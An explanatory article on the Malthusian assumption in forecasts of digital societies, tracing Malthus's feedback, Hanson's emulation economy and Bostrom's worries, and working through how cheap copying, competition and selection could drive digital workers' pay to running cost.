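# The Malthusian assumption in forecasts of digital societies: cheap copying, competition and subsistence wages

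## The assumption and where it came from

The Malthusian assumption in forecasts of digital societies is that competition among cheaply copied workers will push pay down until the typical worker earns just enough to stay in existence, which economists call a subsistence wage. This is expected to happen if software can do any job a person can do, an extra copy costs little more than the hardware it runs on, many independent parties compete to make and hire copies, and no government stops them. People would then keep adding workers for as long as a worker earns more than it costs to run, and each addition would lower pay a little. Economists call the point where this process stops a Malthusian equilibrium, after Thomas Robert Malthus, the English clergyman and economist who described it for human beings in 1798.

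Detailed forecasts of a digital society depend heavily on this claim, because it affects how many digital minds there would be, how hard they would work, which personalities would flourish and who would end up rich. But the claim is conditional, and a forecaster could accept cheap copying but doubt that competition would go unchecked, or accept both but doubt that extra workers would lower anyone's pay.

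### Malthus's feedback and its record

Malthus's argument has two premises. The supply of farmland is fixed, so average output per farmer falls as the number of farmers grows. And people who are better off raise more children.

CORE Econ's *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick*, part of a free economics textbook, illustrates the argument with invented numbers. Subsistence is 500 kg of grain per farmer. When 200 farmers work the land, each produces 855 kg, so families grow. Their children farm the same land, and output per farmer falls until, at 1,500 farmers, it reaches 500 kg and the population stops growing. A better plough then raises output to 600 kg per farmer, and families grow again until there are 2,100 farmers, each producing 500 kg. The population and the total harvest have both grown by 40 percent, the harvest from 750 to 1,050 tonnes.

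In this model, subsistence is the income below which the population shrinks. It can be above starvation level, because if poor couples marry late and have few children, the population can level off while people still eat tolerably well. In a digital society, the corresponding threshold is the income at which nobody finds another copy worth making.

English wages fit the model fairly well for about five centuries. CORE Econ sets population beside an index of average wages in which the level of 1860 counts as 100:

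| Decade | Population (millions) | Wage index |
|---|---|---|
| 1280s | 4.9 | 61 |
| 1490s | 2.3 | 96 |
| 1610s | 4.7 | 57 |
| 1740s | 6.1 | 91 |
| 1790s | 8.3 | 73 |
| 1860s | 19.7 | 100 |

Plague cut the population by about half, and the survivors earned more because they had more and better land to work. As the population recovered, wages fell back. New crops and better rotation raised wages again in the seventeenth century, but by the time Malthus was writing, population growth had reversed much of that gain. A Malthusian equilibrium describes where wages end up, but not how long they take to get there. After the plague, the wage index stayed above 80 in every decade from the 1380s to the 1520s, so English workers earned well above the pre-plague level for a century and a half.

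That delay supports an objection in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025). In it, a historian criticizes readers who use the trap to argue that the institutions of Rome or Sparta could make no difference to how ordinary people lived, since a bigger population would soon consume any gain. If population growth can take six generations to consume a gain, institutions can matter a great deal to the people living under them.

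The last row of the table breaks the pattern. Between the 1790s and the 1860s the population more than doubled, yet wages rose by over a third. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, attributes this to innovation, which came to outpace population growth after the Industrial Revolution. Average income can rise only while output grows faster than population, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described two limits on human population growth. People in rich countries want far fewer children than they could support. The other limit is biological, since a couple can produce only about one child a year, and each child takes a decade and a half to mature.

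The first brake may not be permanent. In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) pointed out that a few centuries is only about a dozen generations, and that a small group that values large families could eventually dominate. The Hutterites, a religious community in the United States, had averaged nine children per family for a century.

Neither brake applies to a mind that runs on a computer. A copy is already adult and trained when it is made, and Bostrom reckoned that a population of such minds could double in days or less. On this reading, two centuries of rising wages are consistent with Malthus because births were slow. But innovation also raised wages, and digital workers might speed up innovation as well as multiply.

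### Digital workers and what subsistence means for them

An emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Older writings call it an upload. To make one, engineers would record the state and connections of each of the brain's small units, such as cells or synapses, and run a model of them all together. Hanson likened this to porting a program to a new machine, which requires knowing the program's language but not understanding the program. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

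"Digital worker" is a wider term that covers emulations and any other software that can do a human's job and that an owner can copy onto new hardware. The closest thing today is the AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. In *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones. These agents can take over parts of many jobs, but the Malthusian forecasts assume workers that can take over whole jobs.

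Subsistence means food and shelter for a human, but for a digital worker it means processors, electricity and cooling, with some floor space and a network connection. If a copy earns too little to pay for these, someone stops running it or runs it more slowly. Hanson wrote of a copy that runs out of money and faces eviction from its own brain and body. An emulation on subsistence pay might spend its free hours comfortably in luxurious virtual surroundings and still have nothing left after paying for its hardware.

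This gives an economy with both kinds of worker two different wage floors, and writers on the subject do not always say which they mean. Barnett explains that in a purely human economy, starvation limits how far wages can fall, because the workforce shrinks and the survivors earn more. Once software can do every job, the floor drops to the cost of the software's energy, which may be far below the cost of feeding a person. Wages in the same economy can therefore fall *to* subsistence for digital workers, who earn their running cost, and *below* subsistence for humans, who cannot live on what they earn.

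The assumption also needs a multipolar outcome, a future in which many agents compete and none controls the world. The alternative is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. A world government would be a singleton, and so might a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as stopping every party from making one more profitable copy.

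### From uploads to the wage debate

Hanson's 1994 essay in the small magazine *Extropy* is the earliest full statement of the argument in this line of work. He argued that if copying is fast, cheap and painless, and enough uploads want copies, can afford them and have permission to make them, their numbers could grow far faster than their wealth. Copying would continue until pay in a trade fell close to the lowest wage that any capable upload would accept. Hanson expected total wealth to rise all the while and did not regard this outcome as a disaster. He advised governments to accept uploads, or at worst to tax them, rather than ban or delay them.

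Ten years later, Bostrom accepted the economics but not the optimism. He called the present an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which human preferences no longer fit the conditions that determine who leaves the most descendants. Rising incomes depend on that mismatch, and free copying would end it, perhaps almost at once. A welfare programme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let uploads reproduce without limit would go bankrupt however fast the economy grew. Bostrom worried most about the kind of mind that would win. Competition might favour minds that never stop working over minds that spend time on friendship, art or play, or even favour systems with no conscious experience. He concluded that only a singleton could control such a process.

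Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 17*, lists the conditions he set: cheap substitutes for human labour, rapid introduction, little regulation and strong protection of property. Human workers then earn roughly the price of their substitutes, and capital takes all the income. The chapter adds that the population grows to the limit of resources if new minds draw on a common pool, and that makers can avoid this by endowing their offspring from their own wealth. Requiring such endowments would keep newcomers from diluting everyone else's wealth, but it is less clear that it would protect wages. In Hanson's version, a copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings, so large numbers of copies can enter a trade without being endowed by anyone.

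Hanson, by then an economist at George Mason University, expanded the argument into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018). He took a single technology, emulation, and applied standard results from physics, economics and the other social sciences to it. Near-subsistence pay is one of those results, and many of his other predictions build on it.

In 2025 and 2026 the question moved into mainstream economics, where it became what humans would earn once AI of any design could do all work, a condition economists call full automation. Barnett guessed at a 1 in 3 chance that human wages crash below human subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which compute, the hardware capacity on which digital workers run, can replace any human skill. Human wages in his model settle at or below the value of the compute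 needed to do the same work. On average they end up higher than before such AI existed, even as labour's share of total income goes to zero. Much of their disagreement comes from what each treats as scarce. Barnett gives great weight in the long run to land and energy, which investment cannot expand, while Restrepo lets compute grow without bound and includes no such fixed factor to limit it.

Others have separated questions that tend to be confused in discussions of "wages". In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that wages may collapse while living standards soar, because people also draw income from investments and other sources. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour's share will probably approach zero, but leaves open whether wages rise in absolute terms. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models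 how labour income changes as the set of tasks that need a human vanishes and machines make human labour more productive in the remaining tasks. Dwarkesh Patel began his June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell by asking what would still be scarce, reasoning that value accrues to whatever is scarce.

Only part of this debate is Malthusian in the old sense of a population growing through reproduction. In most of the models, the workforce grows because firms buy more computing capacity when it is profitable. This is still close to Hanson's argument, since investors, like those willing to copy themselves, add workers until the return no longer covers the cost.

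### Hanson's emulation economy in brief

In Hanson's scenario, many billions of emulations, perhaps trillions, live in a few very dense cities, where racks of hardware take up about as much space as pipes for cooling and transport. Most emulations are copies of about a thousand humans whose minds best suit the work, and the copies of each human form a clan. The typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain. The economy doubles every few weeks to a month, mostly through population growth rather than new ideas, while the industrial economy has taken about 15 years to double. Emulations work for at least half of their waking hours, and their pay barely covers the cost of existing. The era may last only a year or two by the calendar, but emulations experience it as millennia. Biological humans live away from the cities, and most of them retire comfortably on investments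 in the emulation economy.

Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive before programmers learned to write human-level AI from scratch. In late 2026 that looks unlikely, since AI agents are already at work in large numbers and no human emulation is in sight. This does not undermine the wage argument, which requires workers that can be copied, however they were made. It casts more doubt on the predictions that depend on emulations having human personalities.

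### The links of the argument

Written out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Free copying.** Digital workers can do the jobs, and one more of them costs only its hardware and upkeep.
2. **Free entry.** Anyone who expects to profit from another worker may make one, so copies keep coming while pay exceeds running cost.
3. **Selection.** Most minds might refuse to copy themselves for low pay, but the few that accept can fill the market.
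4. **Scarcity.** Some input that investment cannot increase, or can increase only slowly, makes each added worker less productive than the last.
5. **The race with ideas.** Innovation does not raise productivity faster than copying lowers it.
6. **Speed.** Manufacturers build hardware fast enough for pay to fall within the period that the forecast describes.
7. **No effective restraint.** Local laws, taxes and worker cartels fail to hold wages up, and no singleton limits copying.

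None of the seven settles who receives the income that workers no longer earn. The copies could earn subsistence pay while the owners of the hardware, the land or the copies' debts are very wealthy.

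## How free copying pushes a digital worker's pay down to its running cost

In his 1994 essay, Hanson explained how copying affects pay using the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she does not mind whether there are more people like her. The original would keep whatever only one person can have, such as her job, her spouse or a painting, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thought she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. Whether it would depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

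If contract lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy does not need a gift. It could start out owing the price of its hardware, to the original lawyer or to an outside investor who shares the risk, and still prefer existing to not existing. Hanson then dropped the assumption that the lawyer has no feelings about copies. She might like the company and dislike the extra competition for work, but there will be some lowest expected income at which she still agrees to another copy.

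She keeps agreeing to be copied while pay is above that level, and so do her copies, who share her skills and outlook. Each new lawyer lowers pay a little. Most uploads might reject this reasoning, but Hanson thought a few who accepted it would be enough to push pay down, provided they could not conspire to keep their wages high. By the time pay stops falling, many of the earlier lawyers have lost their jobs, but there are more contract lawyers in total, and a large fraction of them are copies of the same woman.

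By itself, this case lowers pay only to the lowest wage that any one capable lawyer will accept. If the least demanding lawyer insists on $15 an hour and a copy costs $2 an hour to run, pay stops falling at $15. For pay to reach $2, some capable upload must be willing to live on almost nothing beyond its hardware, and Hanson expected selection among uploads to produce one.

### What the wage has to cover

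Hanson later broke the wage into parts. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he said that once factories can turn out em computers quickly, the wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of:

- the cost of renting and running enough hardware for one em brain;
- the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies;
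- whatever extra pay it takes to bring two productive ems into competition for the job.

The hardware rent follows from what an investor needs to earn. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, derived it in a formal growth model:

rent per year = price of the computer × (interest rate + yearly rate at which computer prices fall)

The formula includes the fall in computer prices because a computer bought today will be worth less next year, and its owner has to recover the loss. If the computer for one em costs $22,000, interest is 5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years (a continuous decline of about 35 percent a year), the owner needs about 40 percent of $22,000 each year, or $1 per hour of running time. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expected ems on energy-saving hardware to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting the hardware, which brings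 the running cost to $2 an hour.

An hour here means an hour of work at human speed. Hardware cost is roughly proportional to speed, so an em running a thousand times faster than a human costs about a thousand times as much per clock hour and does about a thousand times as much work.

The more copies share the cost of training, the less it adds to each copy's wage. Suppose training a digital contract lawyer costs $300,000 and each copy works for 10,000 hours. Training then adds $3 to the hourly wage if there are ten copies, but only 0.3 cents if there are 10,000.

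A likely reason for the last item is that nobody wants to be second to pay for training. Once two rival ems have learned the same job, the money spent training them can't be recovered, and each can win work by undercutting the other until pay falls to the running cost. An investor who foresees this will not train a second lawyer unless they expect pay to stay somewhat above that cost.

### From $40 an hour to $2

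Suppose a trade pays $40 an hour when copying begins, and each additional copy costs $2 an hour to run. The $2 figure is realistic for AI systems. *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* (Zhu, 2026) uses $2 as the hourly rent of an H100, a common AI chip, at 2024–2025 prices. It estimates that a frontier model needs half an hour to two hours of chip time to match an hour of a senior knowledge worker's output.

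The number of copies needed to bring pay down to $2 depends on the elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which employers increase the hours they buy when pay falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1.5 at every wage, doubling the workforce lowers pay from $40 to about $25. A copy still earns more than twelve times its running cost, so copying continues. Pay falls to $8.62 at ten times the original workforce, $2.95 at fifty times, and $2 at about 89 times (20^1.5).

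If the trade began with 1,000 workers, who together earned $40,000 an hour, it ends with about 89,000 workers who together earn about $179,000. Pay per worker has fallen 20-fold while the total wage bill has risen about 4.5-fold. Other elasticities give very different totals for the same fall in pay:

| Elasticity of labour demand | Workforce multiplied by | Total wage bill multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
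| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 89 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 400 | 20 |

When pay falls by 95 percent, the total wage bill changes by a factor of 20^(elasticity − 1), so it shrinks whenever the elasticity of labor demand is below 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, employers hire only about four and a half times as many workers, and the trade's total earnings fall to less than a quarter of what they were.

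The elasticity of 1.5 is an assumption. Zhu also makes total pay depend on how strongly demand for cognitive work responds to its price, but doesn't estimate that response. In the numerical example for Hanson's growth model, output varies with labour raised to the power 0.25, which implies an elasticity of 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, if every other input stays fixed. At that elasticity, the same fall in pay multiplies the workforce by about 54 and the wage bill by about 2.7.

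In a model of that form, the wage bill grows exactly as fast as output, so labour's share of income stays the same. *The Age of Em* forecasts that wages will take a larger share of world income, which requires employers to respond more strongly to cheap labour than they do in that model. Hanson had argued in 1994 that employers would use more workers and fewer tools once workers were cheap enough. Demand for labour in a single trade could still be inelastic because the amount of work is limited, such as the number of contracts to review.

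The calculation makes two further assumptions. The first is that other inputs do not expand in step with the workforce, which is the only reason pay falls with each added worker. Barnett's example is the United States railway network, which would be very hard to double. The second is that the price of hardware holds steady while the workforce grows 89-fold. In Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Hanson argues that the em population could grow as fast as factories make the computers, but factories may take time to catch up with demand. If they had made only enough computers for ten times the original workforce, employers would pay $8.62 an hour for a worker, and copies competing for a place to run would bid up the hardware rent until it took nearly all of that. The copies would already be living at subsistence, and hardware owners would collect a scarcity rent of about $6.60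 an hour on each one.

### How close pay gets to running cost

The book's own estimate is looser than "subsistence" suggests. Hanson expected almost all wages to fall to no more than roughly four times the cost of hardware and supporting utilities by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 humans who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks (small adjustments to an emulated brain). He assumed that brains would still be too poorly understood to redesign, but trying each tweak on each person would yield a million candidate minds. With a running cost of $2, that allows a wage of up to $8.

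Some estimates are lower. On Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader quoted the book's labour chapter as putting wages at about twice the hardware cost. In *Book review*, Bayesian Investor complained that the book doesn't make clear whether pay is 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence, and took Hanson to be hinting at 50. An unsigned reply below the review, worded as if Hanson wrote it, contains a guess that 10 percent would be typical.

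Some of this spread may arise because the figures count different costs. Hanson pointed out that an em that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three hours of hardware for every hour of work. If hardware costs $2 an hour, that em's subsistence wage is $6. A wage of $8 is four times the cost of running the em for an hour but only a third above its subsistence wage. A copy made at the start of the working day and ended eight hours later needs no hardware time for rest, and Hanson expected most em workers to be short-lived copies for this reason. Competition from them would push the wage back towards $2.

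None of these estimates rests on data. The differences between them would be large for the ems, since an hour of work would buy four hours of existence at a wage of $8 and an hour and six minutes at $2.20. They matter less to the forecast that pay collapses, because even $8 is 80 percent below the starting wage of $40. The wage floor is also likely to fall. In *Variations*, a later chapter of the book, both subsistence pay and median pay fall over the em era as computing gets cheaper.

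### Why skill stops paying and training still does

A good lawyer today earns more than a janitor partly because few people can do her job. Copying removes that scarcity. In a book excerpt published by Econlib, Hanson argued that the most skilled ems can be as plentiful as any others, so the extra pay workers now receive for being smarter, healthier or prettier should mostly disappear. Employers who now limit how many lawyers they hire because lawyers are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

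Training costs do not disappear in the same way, because someone has to pay them before the first copy earns anything. In 1994 Hanson compared this to selling software, where the developer charges more than the cost of producing another copy to recover the cost of writing the program. In his later account, on Overcoming Bias, the clan pays for training and marketing and takes a fraction of each copy's wages in return. A copy may accept a job only if it pays enough to cover the clan's fraction, so it cannot work for bare subsistence.

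A reader there objected that someone would have to enforce the contracts. A copy that faces deletion has little to lose by breaking one, and a single defector can found a new line of copies that undercuts the clan until pay equals the cost of processor time. Hanson replied that clans without such contracts cannot cover their fixed costs, so they go bankrupt. This explains why the surviving clans would have contracts, but not how they would enforce them against a copy that wants to escape. Hanson had warned in 1994 that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies. If clans could not enforce their contracts, ems with existing skills would work for their running cost, and someone other than the clan, such as an employer or a government, would have to fund any new training.

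Being the best in the world at a task still earns a small premium. Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best*, a draft passage for the paperback, sets this premium at the difference in productivity between the best em and the second best. Hanson estimated its size from the spread of human wages. The best of ten billion people would be four to five times as productive as the median person, but only slightly over 3 percent more productive than the runner-up. If the runner-up will work for $2, the best em can charge about $2.06. Hanson calculated that an em could use such a premium to take about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day. He considered this an underestimate, partly because exceptional ability is more common than the normal distribution he used implies.

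### When a condition fails

Pay falls all the way to running cost only if several conditions hold. Digital workers must be close substitutes for the workers they replace, and some of them must be willing to make copies. Lenders must be willing to finance the copies, anyone must be free to enter the trade, and suppliers must not agree to limit supply.

Where copies are poor substitutes, people who can do the work keep their pay, and may earn more as the rest of the economy becomes more productive. Hanson expected early uploads to lack good bodies, which would protect janitors' pay for longer than programmers'. He also thought that a large family of copies might do badly in creative trades because its members think alike, but that this uniformity could help in contract law, where a standard worker can build a reputation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that competition pushes the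 price of work that machines can measure towards the cost of compute, while pay for work they can't measure rises with the productivity of the whole economy. A breakthrough in measuring a task would remove that protection. A shortage of trained uploads protects pay much less, because copies can borrow to learn any trade that pays enough to cover the cost of learning it.

If no capable upload will make copies below some wage, pay stops falling at that wage until one of them accepts less. With a minimum of $15 and an elasticity of 1.5, the workforce grows only about 4.4-fold.

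Without credit, pay still falls, but more slowly, because workers can save up for hardware. A worker who earns $40 an hour and saves $38 of it can buy a $22,000 computer after about 580 hours. Once pay is down to $4 an hour, the worker can save only $2 of it and needs 11,000 hours, so credit matters most when pay is already low. Lenders would also need protection against default. Hanson suggested that they could refuse any upload whose copies had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies, and he noted that the law would have to allow this.

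Without free entry, pay stops falling well above running cost. Suppose one clan or company controls the only mind that can do the job. With an elasticity of 1.5, it makes the most profit by charging three times its cost, or $6 an hour, which is 85 percent below the original $40. If the elasticity is 1 or less, every price rise increases the monopolist's profit, so it would charge just under whatever the remaining human workers ask. Rival suppliers could reach the same prices by agreeing to limit copying, as long as none broke the agreement and no outsider entered the market.

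### When the worker is owned software

The contract lawyer decides for herself whether a copy's life would be worth living. When a company owns an AI agent, it decides how many copies to run and keeps what customers pay. The agent earns no wage, so competition lowers the price of the service instead. Companies with similar software undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of running it. The software does not have to be willing, so that condition no longer applies, but the others apply to the companies.

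In Hanson's growth model, investors put money into machine workers only if they can get it back from what the machines earn, whether they lend to autonomous machines or own machines outright. Hanson told io9 that supply and demand determines the price of labour but not whether ems are slaves or free citizens, and that slavery brings owners little profit when wages are near subsistence. In a reply to critics on Econlib (2016), he said he had never claimed that ems would not be slaves, only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be.

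Workers in such an economy can be poor only if they have minds. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2011), accepted that robots would earn only their subsistence, but said that a robot without mental states no more consumes wages than a toaster eats bread. If he is right, a service price of $2 an hour gives customers cheap labour without causing the robots any hardship.

The price does not fall to zero, even though copying a program costs almost nothing. Zhu describes AI agents as a technology for turning compute into labour, so the price of an hour of agent labour is the amount of compute it uses multiplied by the rent per unit. That comes to $2 for a frontier model, as in the example, and about 10 cents for a small model that can handle a simple task. Human pay for identical work cannot stay above that level for long, a result close to Restrepo's. Customers may also pay more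 than running cost, because the developer has to recover the cost of training the model. Ems pay their clans for the same reason. If one company dominates the supply of compute, it collects a further markup.

Prices for AI services partly fit this picture. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of a token, the small unit of text by which providers charge, fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. The decline sped up around May 2024, which Du attributes to competition. An index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, roughly the change from two equal-sized firms to five. Flagship prices did not follow the same steady decline, and models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that do not. Prices have therefore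 fallen fastest where customers have close substitutes. But cheaper computation accounts for some of the decline, and prices alone do not show how much profit providers still make.

*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) calculates that profit for a proposed marketplace in which AI providers bid to answer users' queries at a guaranteed quality. Almost all the queries go to the cheapest qualified provider, whose average profit per query settles at the difference between its own cost and that of the next cheapest. If those costs were $2.00 and $2.06, the cheapest provider would keep six cents per query, the same margin as the best em in Hanson's calculation.

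## Why a few willing copiers would be enough

Pay falls to the cost of running an upload only if some capable upload will live on it. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that few of the people who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence today, and that if typical values stayed the same, the upload population would stop growing before pay fell that far. But he expected typical values to change quickly, because only uploads who accept low pay would multiply.

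### One upload in a thousand

Suppose there are a million uploads, and 1,000 of them are willing to make copies that earn only their running cost. The other 999,000 never copy themselves. If the willing uploads and their copies double in number every month, they outnumber the others in the tenth month.

| Month | Willing uploads | Share of all uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32,000 | 3% |
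| 10 | 1,024,000 | 51% |
| 15 | 32.8 million | 97% |
| 20 | 1.05 billion | 99.9% |

Nobody changes their mind in this example. All the refusers still exist in month 20, but by then only about one upload in a thousand is a refuser.

The starting share of willing copiers matters little, because their numbers grow exponentially. If one upload in a thousand is willing and the copiers double every month, they will match the number of uploads who refuse in about ten months. If only one in a million is willing, they will need about 20 months. The doubling time matters more, since copiers who start at one in a thousand and double once a year will need about a decade. Doubling every month is roughly the pace of Hanson's emulation economy, and it requires factories and lenders that can keep up.

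The argument also depends on copies sharing the values of the upload they came from. A copy starts with all of those values, whereas human children often reject their parents' values, so Hanson concluded that ideas from the surrounding culture would be less able to interfere with selection among uploads than among humans. Even if a tenth of the willing uploads turned against copying every month and never turned back, the rest would become a majority in a little over 12 months and level off at 80 percent of the population. Their numbers would stop growing only if half of them turned every month.

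Farming may have spread in a similar way. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and that most people would probably not have chosen their way of life. But farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or took up farming.

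It is less clear who the willing uploads would be. Hanson had in mind capable people who value life even when it is hard or short. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, suggested egoists who do not identify with their copies and so do not care what happens to them. Such egoists would be easy to recruit, but each copy would start as the same egoist, now poor, and might be a resentful employee.

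Hanson expected lenders to seek out the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because copies of those people would be the most likely to repay their loans. This would change values faster than blind selection could. He also considered a much nastier method, in which someone alters an upload with the equivalent of drugs or torture and reruns the experiment from the same saved state until it works. He did not advocate this, and he suspected that human values were varied enough to make it unnecessary.

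### What selection rewards

Hanson drew on a model by the economists Hansson and Stuart (1990), who asked in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* which preferences natural selection would leave in an economy where population size depends on people's choices. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that give the greatest biological fitness with the resources available, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain.

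These people would save at the rate economists call the golden rule, which gives every generation the highest consumption that can last. If a family saves less than this, its descendants have too few tools, and if it saves more, too much of its income goes to building and maintaining them. In a standard growth model in which output varies with capital raised to the power 0.3, the best rate is 30 percent. Saving only 10 percent eventually leaves each person with about 20 percent less to consume, and saving 50 percent leaves them with about 11 percent less. People who follow the rule act as if a great-grandchild's welfare mattered as much as their own.

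People's actual saving behavior doesn't fit this prediction well. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, notes that saving rates in rich Western countries are well below the golden rule, though some Asian countries come closer. Other influences, such as risks that hit a whole population at once, might explain the gap. Human preferences might also be far from equilibrium, as Hanson believed.

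Uploads would change what counts as fitness, because they can buy descendants directly. Hanson therefore expected selection to favour the lineage that earns the greatest long-run return on its wealth, whether it invests in copies, skills or rest. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground. Uploads who copy themselves wildly because they like having copies around would be numerous for a while, but they would eventually lose ground too, because a clan that makes more copies than its trade can support has to evict some of them and write off their loans.

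On this account, uploads give up what Hanson called "frills", meaning spending that raises productivity by less than it costs, but they do not become as poor as possible. A lawyer would still pay for a holiday that leaves her working better for the next year, but not for one that she merely enjoys.

Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose a new copy costs $20,000 and has a 1 in 10 chance of earning $300,000 before it runs out of money. A clan that makes a thousand of them spends $20 million and can expect about $30 million back, while about 900 face eviction from their hardware. Many people would refuse those odds. Hanson thought selection would favour people who see such an ending as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, because they lose only their experiences since the last copy was made.

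In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he later predicted that descendants shaped by enough selection, biological or artificial, would simply and abstractly value having more descendants. He partly changed his mind in *More On Evolved Values*, on the grounds that the values people consciously profess serve mainly to make a good impression. An upload might therefore make decisions that help its lineage grow even if it sincerely denied caring about that.

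### The dreamtime argument

Rich people have few children, which is the obvious evidence against this argument. Hanson answers that the modern era is a "dreamtime", a short period in which wealth protects people from the consequences of behaviour that selection would otherwise remove. His leading example is low fertility. First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* quotes his description of the present as "the most consistently and consequentially deluded and unadaptive of any era ever". On this view, human surroundings have changed faster than human values could adapt, so a few generations of small families show only that selection has not caught up.

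Assadi gives two reasons to expect population growth to catch up. First, if people can extract only limited wealth from a fixed stock of resources, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then bring it back down to subsistence. Second, rapid technological change keeps altering which habits are advantageous, so selection doesn't have time to make any of them dominant. It will have that time if technology settles down.

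But the dreamtime has already lasted a long time. Family size in western Europe has been falling, with interruptions, since the nineteenth century, and most poorer countries have followed. Assadi lists other practices that seem to survive despite hurting competitiveness, such as heavy restrictions on nuclear power, and notes that constitutions and religious customs can last for centuries. The claim that all such cases are temporary is hard to test, because it comes with no date by which they should end.

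There is some evidence of selection for higher fertility in humans. Bostrom cites research in which Catholic women had about 20 percent more reproductive success than other women, along with evidence that genes influence how many children people have. But higher fertility spreads only if the children also have large families. A religious community with three surviving children per couple stops growing if a third of those children leave and have small families like their neighbours.

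The persistence of small families is therefore a serious objection to forecasts about humans, but a much weaker one to forecasts about uploads. Families have stayed small partly because births are slow and because children take their values from the wider society. Copying removes the first cause and greatly weakens the second. The uploads in the example double ten times in ten months, which would take a human population that doubled every generation about 250 years.

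### What else might disappear

Bostrom accepted this reasoning and worried about what selection would remove besides reluctance to copy. He described two possibilities as reasons for doubt about the future, not as predictions.

In the milder scenario, work crowds out everything else. People enjoy humour, games, art and friendship partly because those tastes helped their ancestors to reproduce. In an upload economy, the most competitive way to live might be endless drudgery aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". The workers would still be conscious, but their lives would lack most of what makes life worth living.

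In the other scenario, engineers learn to separate the parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload might then rent specialist modules to do its arithmetic, then its language, and finally to make its personal decisions. Uploads who preferred to think for themselves would lose business to those who did not. Standard modules that fit together easily would be the most productive. The result could be a rich and complicated society with no conscious beings in it.

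Bostrom doubted the hope that play or art would survive among digital minds as a way to advertise fitness. Animals and people put on extravagant displays, such as the peacock's tail, because displays that are hard to fake show fitness. But many of these displays exist to attract mates, and uploads reproduce without mates. Having an auditor inspect a mind directly would also take fewer resources than a display. Even if displays survived, they might be worthless, like the ceremonies in which chiefs of the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

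Whether any of this happens depends on how much play and consciousness contribute to good work, which nobody knows. Hanson's account allows for any trait that earns enough to cover its cost. Assadi writes that competition could make digital minds more committed to their jobs by giving them more joy in the work or more fear of doing it badly. An employer who cared only about output would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

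The effect of selection also depends on how long it runs. Suppose one line of uploads puts all its surplus into new copies and doubles every month, while another spends 5 percent of its surplus on enjoyment and grows by 95 percent a month. After two years, about as long as Hanson expects the emulation era to last, the second line is still a little over half the size of the first. A line that never copied itself would be almost 17 million times smaller. So selection could make refusers a negligible share of the population within the era but have little effect on modest pleasures, at least among uploads with some income to spare. Bostrom's society of modules would probably come later still, since Hanson assumes that brains remain too poorly understood to take apart until the era is ending.

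### Minds that fix their own goals

Digital minds may be able to stop their values from drifting. Bostrom noted that uploads could check each copy against the original before running it, and that error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes extremely rare. An upload that wanted a new ability could first appoint a copy of itself to oversee the change and reverse it if it altered the upload's character. Assadi adds that AI systems need not age or die. In human societies, values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. If an AI system's goals did drift, engineers might be able to restore an earlier version.

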